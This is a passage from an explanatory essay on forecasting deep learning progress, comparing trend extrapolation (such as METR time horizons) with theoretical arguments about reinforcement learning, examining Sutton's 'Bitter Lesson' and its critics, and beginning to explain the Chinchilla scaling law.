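# Theory versus empirical trends in forecasting deep learning, in light of the bitter lesson

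## Two ways to forecast deep learning, and the terms they use

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains artificial neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values. Its best-known products are large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. Companies, governments and researchers try to forecast what these models will be able to do in a few years. They can measure past models and extend the trend, or reason about what a training method can achieve. The two approaches often agree. When they disagree, people in the field often cite "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, as a reason to trust the trend.

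One question on which theory and empirical trends currently conflict is whether models trained by reinforcement learning (RL) will keep improving at their recent rate. In RL, the model attempts a task, a checker scores the result, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Developers began using RL on a large scale around 2024, and it produced "reasoning models" such as OpenAI's o1, which write out long chains of working before they answer.

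A trend-follower would answer yes, based on measurements. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the time horizon of models, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR (2026) put the doubling time of this horizon since 2023 at 131 days, or roughly a sevenfold increase each year. If the best model can do four-hour tasks half the time, the trend-follower expects that a year later one will do 28-hour tasks half the time. METR issued a new version of its chart in November 2026, with longer and more open-ended tasks, and still found some capabilities growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

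A theorist would start from the training method. An attempt at a hard task can run to thousands or even millions of words and symbols, but the model gets only one pass-or-fail verdict at the end, so longer tasks require more computation per verdict. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used this reasoning in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), and expected the gains from RL to be deep but narrow. The theorist would therefore answer "probably not", or "only on the tasks that developers train for".

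### How a language model learns

A neural network's parameters are the values that training adjusts. A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words drawn from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-3 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and GPT-4 has about 100,000. Ord's essay puts GPT-4 at around a trillion parameters, trained on around ten trillion tokens of text.

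Compute means computation, usually counted in arithmetic operations. Training compute is the computation used to produce a model. Inference compute is the computation used to run the model afterwards, and it rises with the length of the output because the network runs again for each new token. Training compute for leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to figures in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND.

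Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model predicts each next token in a large body of text. Given "Water boils at 100 degrees", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the next token in the text is "Celsius", the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make "Celsius" more probable. It does this for every token in the text. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any passage but has not been trained specifically to complete tasks.

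Outcome-based RL comes afterwards. The model produces a whole attempt at a task, called a rollout or an episode, and a checker looks only at the result. The checker may compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or run tests on the code written for a programming task. *F-GRPO* (2026), a technical paper on this kind of training, gives the usual formal version, in which the model generates N rollouts for each task and each rollout receives a reward, typically 1 if the result is correct and 0 or −1 if it is wrong. The pass rate is the probability that a rollout succeeds.

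If two rollouts in a group of eight succeed, the estimated pass rate is 0.25. Training then makes the tokens in the two successful rollouts more likely and those in the six failures less likely. If all eight fail, their rewards are identical, so a method that compares rollouts within a group provides no training signal. RL therefore depends on a base model that already succeeds sometimes.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described this division of labour in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. In his simplified account, pre-training creates the capabilities and later techniques, such as RL, draw them out. Experimenters have tried to settle whether RL only draws out capabilities that are already there.

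### Measuring information with a coin

The theorist's case uses information theory, the mathematics of how much an observer learns from an outcome. Its basic quantity is surprisal, measured in bits. An outcome with probability p has a surprisal of −log₂ p bits. Each result of a fair coin toss has probability 0.5, so learning the result gives −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit. If a bent coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads gives only 0.15 bits, while tails, with probability 0.1, gives 3.32 bits.

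Entropy is the average surprisal, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and the bent coin has 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. Tails is very informative on the bent coin, but it is too rare to make up for the uninformative heads. The same calculation applies to a pass-or-fail verdict, which can carry 1 bit at a pass rate of 0.5 but only about 0.47 bits at a pass rate of 0.9 or 0.1.

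Both calculations assume an observer who knows the true odds. Cross-entropy is the average surprisal of an observer whose odds may be wrong. A gambler who thinks the bent coin is fair gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each, so every toss surprises him by 1 bit. Someone with the right odds would average 0.47 bits. The difference, 0.53 bits, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the part of his average surprisal that comes from his own error. In symbols, if p is the true probability of each outcome and q the assumed one, cross-entropy is −Σ p log₂ q, and KL divergence is cross-entropy minus entropy.

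| True chance of heads | Assumed chance of heads | Entropy (bits) | Cross-entropy (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.74 | 0.74 |

The last two rows show that the severity of an error depends on its direction. Being overconfident about a fair coin is worse than being too cautious about a bent one.

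A language model in pre-training is in the same position as the gambler, but with some 100,000 possible outcomes instead of two. Its cross-entropy loss is its average surprisal at the true next token, and lower is better. A model with no knowledge would give every token the same probability and have a loss of log₂ 100,000, or 16.6 bits. Training can reduce only the part of the loss that is KL divergence. The rest is the entropy of the text itself, which is above zero because some tokens can't be predicted with certainty, such as the surname after "The witness was a Mr". Nobody knows how large this entropy is for real text, and Pachocki's post lists that among the weaknesses of loss as a measure, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

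Researchers often use natural logarithms, which give the loss in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Perplexity is e raised to the loss in nats. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss, as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on a set of its own code that it kept out of training. If those figures are in nats, the perplexities are about 2.7 and 2.5, so GPT-3.5's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and GPT-4's as a choice among 2.5.

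### From theorem to forecast

A theorem is a statement proved from stated assumptions. An experiment can show that those assumptions fail in a real case, but it cannot refute the theorem itself. A theoretical argument applies theorems and general reasoning to real systems, using unproved estimates and simplifications. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, and events can prove it wrong. Getting from a theorem to a forecast requires bridging premises, which are assumptions that connect a proved or measured result to a claim about capabilities.

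These premises are easy to miss. Suppose a researcher trains eight copies of a model without any information about which answers are right, then scores all eight with a checker and keeps the best. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a paper about training with random rewards, includes a lemma that choosing among N fixed candidates conveys at most log₂ N bits about the checker, because a choice with N possible values cannot have a higher entropy than that. For eight candidates the limit is 3 bits. If the models score 40, 42, 45, 47, 50, 52, 54 and 70 per cent, the best is still 20 points above the average of 50. The lemma is correct, but a forecaster who concludes from it that picking the best of eight cannot raise the score much has added the premise that few bits mean a small gain. The paper itself notes that a little selection information can correspond to a large difference in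 score.

The argument about RL has the same structure. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most 1 bit per rollout, a bound that the blogger jeffhernandez1995 (2025) derives for a toy model. To conclude that progress will slow, a forecaster must also assume, without support from the derivation, that rewards will stay pass-or-fail and that useful improvement takes a great many bits. The blogger points out that a reward for each token could carry far more information, and treats the choice of reward as a design decision. Ord concedes that partial credit might help and that some bits are worth more to a user than others, so such arguments may turn out "to carry a lot less weight than they initially suggest".

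### What a trend forecast assumes

Extending a line on a chart also depends on the premise that whatever caused the trend will persist, even though the method looks free of theory. Sarma and colleagues note this limitation, writing that trend extrapolation "assumes continuity".

Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for pre-training and 1 unit for RL. A tenfold increase in RL compute raises the total from 101 to 110, which the developer will barely notice. A second tenfold increase raises it to 200, and a third to 1,100. If each increase brings the same improvement, a chart of performance against RL compute on a log scale shows a straight line after two steps, but it doesn't show that the third would multiply total compute by 5.5. Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that something like this has already happened, that the rapid gains were possible because RL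 started from a very low base, and that increases on that scale will soon be impractical.

Other observers give different causes for the recent pace. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes that progress in OpenAI's models sped up once in 2024, and in Anthropic's once in late 2025, each time by a factor of about two, and suggests that both jumps mark the arrival of large-scale RL. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's investigators attribute most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI systems that now do part of the research. If the investigators are right, better systems could speed up research further, whereas nostalgebraist's explanation implies a single step.

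*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that pre-training has changed pace too. The loss of OpenAI's base models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. Ord worries that this acceleration is an artefact of measurement, but if it is real, some of the recent improvement in RL-trained models comes from better base models, so their "recent rate" does not measure RL alone.

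The forecaster must also choose a curve. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. A straight line through those two points gives 69% after seven more months, 92% after 14 and an impossible 115% after 21. An S-shaped curve, on which the odds of success grow by a constant factor, gives 71%, 87% and 95%. The two forecasts are nearly the same for the first seven months. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a straight line and an S-curve, both drawn against the logarithm of compute, fitted the scores from training runs about equally well within the measured range. Which one did better beyond that range varied by run and benchmark.

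Finally, what the chart measures has to represent what people care about. Benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark, so Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they overstate the length of task a model can handle in real work. There is a similar gap between loss and abilities. Loss fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and beyond, but OpenAI says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

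### The dispute

Both sides can accept the same theorems and charts, but when the two conflict, they disagree about which bridging premises to trust in getting from that evidence to a forecast. Those who rely on trends think a long series of measurements is more trustworthy than an argument with unproved steps, because the measurements already include effects that no theory has described. Those who rely on theory reply that the series is short, that it comes from years of exceptional growth in spending, and that understanding how a method works can help forecasters anticipate a change in the trend before it appears in the data. A forecaster who has to make a numerical prediction about next year's models needs some rule for deciding between the two approaches.

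## The historical evidence: Sutton's bitter lesson

Many people take that rule from the history of AI, usually through Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton looked back over 70 years of research and concluded that general methods that make use of computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". He called the lesson bitter because the losing methods were the ones built on researchers' own understanding of the problem.

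### The four cases and the pattern

Sutton drew his evidence from four fields. In each, researchers wrote their knowledge of the subject into their programs, but programs that relied more on computation later performed better.

| Field | What researchers built in | What overtook it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Understanding of the special structure of the game | Massive search, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
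| Go | Understanding of the game, so that programs needed less search | Search combined with learning from self-play |
| Speech recognition | Knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract | Hidden Markov models, then deep learning |
| Computer vision | Edges, generalised cylinders and SIFT features | Deep neural networks |

A hidden Markov model represents speech as a chain of unobserved states, each of which produces sounds with certain probabilities. Researchers estimate the probabilities from recordings, so they need much less theory about how people speak. SIFT is a hand-designed method for describing distinctive points in an image.

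Sutton saw the same sequence in all four fields:

1. Researchers build their knowledge into the system.
2. This helps in the short term, and they find the work satisfying.
3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way.
4. A breakthrough comes from an opposing approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

Sutton singled out search and learning because they seem to keep improving however much computation they get. Search means trying many possibilities and keeping the best, and learning means adjusting a program in response to data.

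Sutton attributes the pattern to the exponentially falling price of computation. If the price halves every two years, a fixed budget buys 32 times as much computation after ten years and about 1,000 times as much after 20. At that rate, if expert knowledge improves a program as much as ten times the computation would, a rival without that knowledge catches up in less than seven years. In principle the first team could keep its lead by using the cheaper computation too. Sutton accepts that building in knowledge and using more computation need not conflict, but he thinks they do in practice, because researchers have limited time and because built-in knowledge complicates a program in ways that make extra computation harder to use.

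### One case in detail: Go

Go is a board game in which two players place black and white stones to surround territory. A player usually has many more possible moves than in chess, so a program that looks ahead has to consider far more continuations. Early programmers tried to reduce this search by using human understanding of the game, which is the first step in Sutton's sequence.

The results encouraged more work, but Go programs remained weaker than the best players. Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, recalls that in 2010 a human won a public match against the best publicly available single-computer program. That supported the common view that Go would remain hard for machines for the foreseeable future.

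The breakthrough in Go came in 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Programs of this kind play against themselves and record who wins. Training then adjusts a neural network, called a value function, to predict the winner from the position on the board. During a game, the program searches several moves ahead and uses the value function to judge the positions it reaches. More computation helps because the program can learn from more games and examine more continuations.

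AlphaGo had also learned from records of human games, but its successors did not. In his notes on Sutton's essay, the scientist and writer Michael Nielsen points to two of them, neither of which had any hand-designed features. AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone, and MuZero learned those games and 57 Atari video games.

Go therefore fits the last step very well, but the evidence for the third step is weaker. Sutton says that the early efforts "proved irrelevant, or worse", but nobody can rerun the history of Go without them to see whether they delayed the breakthrough.

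### Human knowledge in the winning programs

Chess is less clear evidence for the bitter lesson. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov, examined about 200 million positions a second, but Nielsen points out that it judged those positions with roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess. One of them gave a rook blocked by a pawn about half the credit it would get for an open line if that pawn could capture an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's developers considered this feature critically important in the second game of the 1997 match. They had added many others after experts analysed games earlier versions had lost.

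Nielsen concludes that Deep Blue was a hybrid of search and expertise. He guesses that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue on the computers of 1997. He objects that "ultimately" in Sutton's claim could mean five years or a hundred, so the claim can't be used to predict which approach will be best over the next five to ten years.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week, in *A Better Lesson*. One of his examples was the convolutional network, then the standard method for labelling images. It applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so if it can detect a wheel in one corner, it can detect one anywhere. Its designers built this in because they knew that objects can appear anywhere in a picture. Brooks thought a network that had to learn this from examples would need many orders of magnitude more computation.

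Brooks argued more broadly that neural networks still depend on human work, since people choose their structure and training procedure and assemble and label the data. He called it "sleight of hand" to count only the knowledge that programmers write directly into a system.

Sutton concedes part of this in his essay when he notes that modern vision systems use convolution and certain invariances. The dispute is partly about how much built-in structure is too much. A useful test, suggested by a reader of Brooks's post, is whether the built-in knowledge rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones.

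Some examples from physics pass this test. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer on lattice field theory, a way of calculating how particles behave by dividing space and time into a grid. Cranmer says some problems in this field are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become tractable when researchers build in the theory's symmetries. A symmetry is a change that makes no difference, such as moving a whole experiment one metre to the left. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind replied that combining symmetry with learning had also driven progress in protein folding and molecular dynamics. He thinks the bitter lesson applies more where people's knowledge is weak or hard to express in mathematics.

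### Why the lesson might hold

The statistical distinction between bias and variance can explain both Sutton's cases and the physicists' exceptions. Bias is error from a wrong assumption. Variance is error from having too few observations, and it shrinks as observations accumulate.

Suppose a road journey takes 32 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. An engineer's formula puts the average at 30 minutes, which is 2 minutes too low, so its squared error is 4. Someone who instead averages n recorded journeys has an expected squared error of 100/n. A third person takes the midpoint between the formula's prediction and the recorded average.

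| Journeys recorded | Formula | Average of the data | Midpoint of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 6 |
| 25 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 100 | 4 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 400 | 4 | 0.25 | 1.06 |

With five journeys, the formula is best. With 25, the hybrid is best, as Nielsen thinks was true of chess in 1997. With 100 or more, the data alone do better, and including the formula makes the hybrid worse. Hand-built features are like the formula, and general learning methods are like the average. More computation lets developers train larger models on more examples, which reduces variance but cannot correct a false assumption that someone has built into the model.

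A symmetry of physics is like a formula with no error, so the average never becomes more accurate than it. In general, the average is more accurate than the formula once n exceeds s²/b², where s is the standard deviation and b is the formula's bias. This also shows why the lesson doesn't predict dates. A forecaster would need to know the size of b, and an engineer who knew that would correct the formula.

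The explanation also depends on having enough relevant data. If builders change the road every month, last year's journeys are little use and n cannot grow large. Lukas (2026) argues on these grounds in *Epistemic Compression* that the bitter lesson holds only where the rules are stable and data are plentiful, as in games and protein folding, and that simple models built on expert knowledge do better in medicine and finance.

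One of Lukas's tests used records of 68,546 intensive care stays. He measured how often each model assigned a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. A neural network scored 0.954 on its training data but only 0.760 on later patients, while a simple model with features chosen by experts scored 0.733 and 0.739 respectively. Lukas considers the simple model better because its score was more stable, but the neural network still ranked the later patients slightly more accurately. A high score on old data can therefore be a poor guide to performance on new data, which matters when extrapolating from benchmarks, but the experiment doesn't show that expert knowledge beat computation.

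### Are language models an example?

For years, developers improved large language models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text, so the models look like the lesson's greatest success. Rogers (2026) argues in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* that they may not fit the lesson, because the text they learn from consists of human knowledge. Her argument applies even to a "soft" reading of Sutton, on which methods that rely on computation have historically beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. She doubts that many language researchers seriously hold the "hard" reading, on which scale is all that anyone needs.

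Rogers thinks the comparison with games misled people. A Go program can generate as many positions as it needs and determine for certain who won, but people have to write text, and its quality depends on why they write it. Developers also select training text to raise scores on particular benchmarks, which Rogers compares to the older practice of writing hundreds of language patterns by hand. In her slides for the same work, she says text produced by models doesn't solve the problem because it can provide more examples of a format, such as a summary, but no new facts.

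Someone could object that Sutton was criticising knowledge that researchers build into a program's design, and nobody designed a language model's knowledge of chemistry. Rogers accepts that Sutton meant researchers' knowledge, but she thinks this leaves a large loophole. The loophole matters for forecasting because the supply of human text is limited and does not double every two years.

Her argument applies only partly to outcome-based RL. When a checker runs tests on a program that a model has written, the result is information that no human supplied, like the result of a game of Go. But people still have to prepare many of the tasks. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who attributes part of the recent improvement on benchmarks to the billions of dollars that developers have spent on doctors, scientists and other experts, who write questions and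 examples of reasoning for models to learn from. Millidge compares this to the era of expert systems, when programmers wrote specialists' rules directly into software, and says it made him expect slightly slower progress. If he is right, a chart of scores against training compute leaves out the cost of expert labour, which doesn't fall as chips improve.

Sutton has doubts about language models as well. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told him that people use his essay to justify scaling them up. Sutton replied that it was "an interesting question" whether they were a case of the bitter lesson, since they use massive computation but also put in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience, by acting and observing what happens, to overtake language models, and said this would be another instance of the lesson.

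Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton answered that researchers could always have started with human knowledge and added scalable methods afterwards, but that in practice this had always turned out badly. He speculated that people become attached to their first approach. Go gives him some support, since AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, became stronger than AlphaGo. But AlphaGo, which learned from both human games and self-play, came first and beat Lee Sedol in 2016, so a forecaster who had dismissed that combination would have been wrong about the match.

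Patel argued in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) that learning by imitation complements RL. According to a transcript of the episode, he expects language models to reach artificial general intelligence first and then build systems that follow Sutton's vision. Sutton gave no date for the change he predicts, so the progress of language models since the interview doesn't refute him, but his prediction is also of little help in forecasting the next two years.

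### Will computation keep getting cheaper?

In 2019 Brooks also disputed Sutton's premise that the cost of computation keeps falling. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the computing power on a chip, was slowing, and he reported that some chip designers saw the doubling time lengthening from one year towards 20. Only very large companies could afford to train many of the new networks. The computers in self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 watts for a human brain. Engineers were responding with chips specialised for neural networks, but Brooks objected that these chips take human ingenuity to design and are tied to particular kinds of network.

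Nielsen's reasons to expect further price falls include specialised chips and circuits stacked in three dimensions. He guesses that computation per unit of cost could still improve by a factor of a million or more over the next few decades, even as Moore's law gradually slows. That looks generous, because a millionfold improvement in 30 years would require a doubling every 18 months, which would not be much of a slowdown.

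Two years later, a panel of prominent researchers sided with Brooks. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University project, had asked the panel to assess his disagreement with Sutton. AI100's *Does it appear "building in how we think" works* (2021) listed the end of Moore's law, the size of models, the shortage of data and the brittleness of trained systems as limits on general methods. Writing 14 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the panel said that the recent dominance of deep learning "may be coming to an end" and suggested that combining neural networks with older symbolic methods might make the most progress over the following decade.

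The panel's timing was poor, but one of its arguments about cost was correct. It noted that the computation used in the largest training runs had been doubling about every three and a half months, or growing almost elevenfold a year, and called that rate unsupportable. Sarma and colleagues' study for RAND reports long-run growth of four- to sixfold a year. So the fastest growth did not last, but deep learning remained dominant.

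Even fourfold growth is much faster than any plausible fall in the price of computation, and developers achieved it largely by spending more. Sutton's argument is about price, which researchers can reasonably expect to keep falling for some time. It does not cover budgets, which investors can stop increasing in any year, so a forecaster cannot rely on it alone to predict continued fourfold growth.

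### Counting papers

Sutton chose his four cases himself, which raises the question of whether a more systematic sample would show the same pattern. Yousefi and Collins (2024), in *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, tried to find out for computer vision. They took a random sample of 200 papers a year from CVPR, a leading conference in the field, for 2005 to 2024. Three language models read each title and abstract and scored it from 0 to 10 on five questions:

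- Does the paper favour learning over human engineering?
- Does it favour search over hand-designed rules of thumb?
- Can its method improve as computation grows?
- Is its method general?
- Does it rely on basic principles of computation instead of imitating human thought?

The models agreed moderately well on the first four questions, with intraclass correlations of 0.57 to 0.69, where 1 means perfect agreement. On the last question the correlation was only 0.18. Yousefi and Collins had no human ratings to compare with the models' ratings, so the models could have agreed because they all made the same mistakes.

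Yousefi and Collins report a shift in the field towards general learning methods and greater use of computation. They also checked whether papers with higher scores had more citations. In most years the total score explained less than 5% of the variation in citations, but the figure rose from 2015 onwards and passed 15% in some later years. Among papers from 2016, an extra point for learning over engineering was associated with 89% more citations when the other scores were equal.

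The results for search are less favourable to Sutton, who names search and learning as the two methods that scale. In every year from 2016 to 2021, papers with higher scores for search had fewer citations, other things being equal. In 2020, each extra point was associated with about a third fewer citations. Yousefi and Collins warn against reading much into any single score, because the five scores are strongly correlated.

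Citations measure what researchers noticed, and a method can attract attention because it is fashionable. The models that scored the papers had also learned from text written after deep learning had succeeded, which may have affected their scores for older papers. The study is reasonable evidence that vision researchers changed their approach, but it cannot establish that the change caused better performance, or that computation was the reason.

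Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, instead attributes the recent speed of progress to three practices that spread through the field together: shared data, shared code, and public competitions with a common measure of success. Such competitions had already produced large improvements in face, fingerprint and voice recognition before deep learning became popular. The neural network AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs had to label photographs, but Donoho believes a quite different method could have achieved the same jump in performance. With similar investment, that method might have kept improving in the same way.

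As Donoho acknowledges, computation grew enormously over the same period, so we can't distinguish his explanation from Sutton's from the history alone. The rival methods he imagines would still have learned from large amounts of data, so his account is compatible with preferring learning to hand-built knowledge. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that a forecaster can predict progress from computation alone.

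### From the lesson to forecasts

People used the lesson to guide investment before they used it to make forecasts. Nielsen quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who described OpenAI as betting that simple methods would become powerful when scaled up. OpenAI lacked a patron as rich as DeepMind's owner, Google, so it created a for-profit subsidiary that could raise money for computation and staff. Belief in the lesson thus helped create the growth in training compute that forecasters now extrapolate.

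Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has given one of the most explicit versions of the lesson as a forecast. In February 2026 Patel, in *Dario Amodei*, asked him what the case for scaling had become now that developers rely on RL. Amodei said that he still believed what he had written in 2017 in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and that Sutton's essay had later made basically the same claim. On this view clever new techniques matter very little. Amodei recalled listing seven things that do matter:

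- the amount of computation
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
- an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting the next token or reaching a goal in RL
- two further items that keep the numerical calculations stable during training

This list is broader than Sutton's argument. It includes the quality of data, which is where Rogers and Brooks say that human knowledge enters.

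Amodei said that RL now scales the way pre-training does. Other companies have reported that performance on mathematics contests rises linearly with the logarithm of training time, and he said that Anthropic sees the same pattern on a wide variety of RL tasks. Patel had pointed out that nobody has published a scaling law for RL comparable to those for pre-training, so outsiders cannot check the wider claim.

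Patel then raised a theoretical objection in the spirit of Sutton. Developers spend billions of dollars on data, computation and custom training tasks to teach models skills that people learn quickly, such as using a spreadsheet. To Patel, this suggests that the models lack something essential.

Amodei replied that broad enough training would produce general skills, by analogy with OpenAI's early language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of text and generalised poorly, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to do things nobody had trained it to do. He expects the same of RL as developers extend it from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. This analogy is a bridging premise, and the measured trend tests it only if the measurements include tasks unlike those used in training.

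Amodei agreed that it was "a genuine puzzle" that models need trillions of words and people do not, but he guessed that it probably doesn't matter. He suggested that training might be compared partly with human evolution, which also took a very long time, and not just with one person's education. He put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. Part of his remaining doubt concerned tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars.

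Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a formal model of how AI might affect the economy, similarly emphasizes computation. In the model, investment buys "effective compute", which is computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a new algorithm achieves the same result with half the computation, effective compute doubles. Effective compute determines the share of work tasks that AI can automate. Automation increases output, part of which goes into further investment.

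Epoch AI, the research institute that built the model, notes that the model leaves out the availability and quality of data and treats all algorithmic progress as a single quantity with the same effect at every scale. These simplifications make the calculations manageable, but they prevent the model from representing an objection like Ord's. If a unit of computation achieves less in RL than in pre-training, or less on long tasks than on short ones, a forecaster has to account for that separately.

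### Does the lesson justify discounting theory?

Forecasters who cite Sutton against theoretical objections rarely spell out the steps. A full version of the argument would be:

1. In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, general methods that used growing computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge.
2. The same pattern will hold in the cases that forecasters care about now.
3. Language models trained with RL are the general method in the present case.
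4. A theoretical objection to a general method is the same kind of thing as a hand-built feature, and computation will make it equally irrelevant.
5. Forecasters should therefore discount theoretical objections and extend the trend.

The first premise is broadly accurate, although Deep Blue was a hybrid. The second assumes that Sutton's cases are typical. Nielsen points out that nobody uses deep learning to build operating systems or pocket calculators, and that human insight has done far more than Moore's law to speed up the factoring of large numbers. One could object that these are not AI problems, but Nielsen answers that this amounts to defining AI as the problems that hand-written methods handle badly, which makes the lesson true by definition.

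Sutton may not accept the third premise. If language models owe their success to human knowledge, they belong with the methods that improve quickly, level off and give way to something else. A forecaster who applied the lesson this way would expect AI to keep advancing but the current method to stall, which is close to what the theorist predicts about RL on language models.

The fourth premise rests on a confusion between hand-built features and proofs of limits. A better program can leave out a hand-built feature, but a proven limit applies to every program of a certain kind. For example, a program that sorts 1,000 names by comparing them two at a time must distinguish between 1,000! possible orders. Each comparison supplies at most 1 bit, so in the worst case the program needs at least log₂(1,000!), or about 8,530, comparisons. A faster computer does each comparison in less time but cannot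 reduce the number required.

Limits of this kind still hold only under certain conditions. If the items are whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, a program can put each one straight into a numbered slot without comparing any of them, so the proof no longer applies, though it remains correct. A forecaster who meets a theoretical limit should therefore ask whether developers can change the method so that the limit's conditions fail, and how soon. Forecasters can't answer that question for RL from the history of chess or speech recognition.

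The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises, because Sutton compares ways of building systems, not ways of forecasting them. Supporting it would require showing that people who extended trends made better predictions than people who reasoned from theory, and Sutton's essay contains no such comparison. Simple extrapolation even fails at two points in his four-step pattern. A forecaster who extended the early progress of hand-built programs would have missed the plateau, and one who extended the plateau would have missed the breakthrough. In 2010, for example, the record of Go programs was one reason to think Go would stay hard.

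The lesson does justify some scepticism about objections that a system cannot acquire an ability unless people build it in. In 2019, for example, Brooks argued that image classifiers would keep making absurd mistakes about road signs because they lacked the human ability to recognise a colour under different lighting. He was reasoning from how people see, much as the early chess and speech researchers had reasoned from how people play and talk. Those researchers' record is poor enough that a forecaster should want strong additional evidence before relying on a similar argument.

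Ord argues that learning from one verdict per attempt makes RL take so much computation that developers will soon be unable to afford further large increases. He does not claim that they need to build in human insight. Sutton's lesson assumes that computation will be affordable, so citing it against Ord assumes the point in dispute. A better reply would have to show how much performance developers gain from each increase in RL compute, and what each increase costs.

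## The evidence of fitted curves: scaling laws and capability trends

Scaling laws are formulas fitted to pre-training experiments that relate a model's performance to compute, model size or data. They predict a model's loss well, but loss predicts what the model can do less reliably. Some forecasters therefore ignore loss and plot capability directly against time.

### Fitting a scaling law

The best-known law comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* in 2022. It has the form

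L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the predicted cross-entropy loss, in nats per token.
- N is the number of parameters in the model.
- D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text.
- A and α set the size of the penalty for having a finite model, and how fast it shrinks as N grows.
- B and β do the same for the penalty for having finite data.

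Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and recorded the loss of each. A program then searched for the five constants that brought the formula closest to the recorded losses. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

The team then trained a much larger model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. For that model the formula gives:

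- model penalty: 406.4 / (70 billion)^0.34 = 0.083
- data penalty: 410.7 / (1.4 trillion)^0.28 = 0.163
- loss: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

Chinchilla's predicted loss is therefore about 0.25 above E, and two-thirds of that gap comes from limited data. Halving the model penalty takes nearly eight times as many parameters, and halving the data penalty takes about 12 times as many tokens. Each further halving multiplies the requirement by the same factor.

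Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget must choose between a larger model and more text. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher used a similar amount of compute to Chinchilla, but with 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, and Chinchilla did outperform it on a wide range of tasks.

### Two corrections to the law

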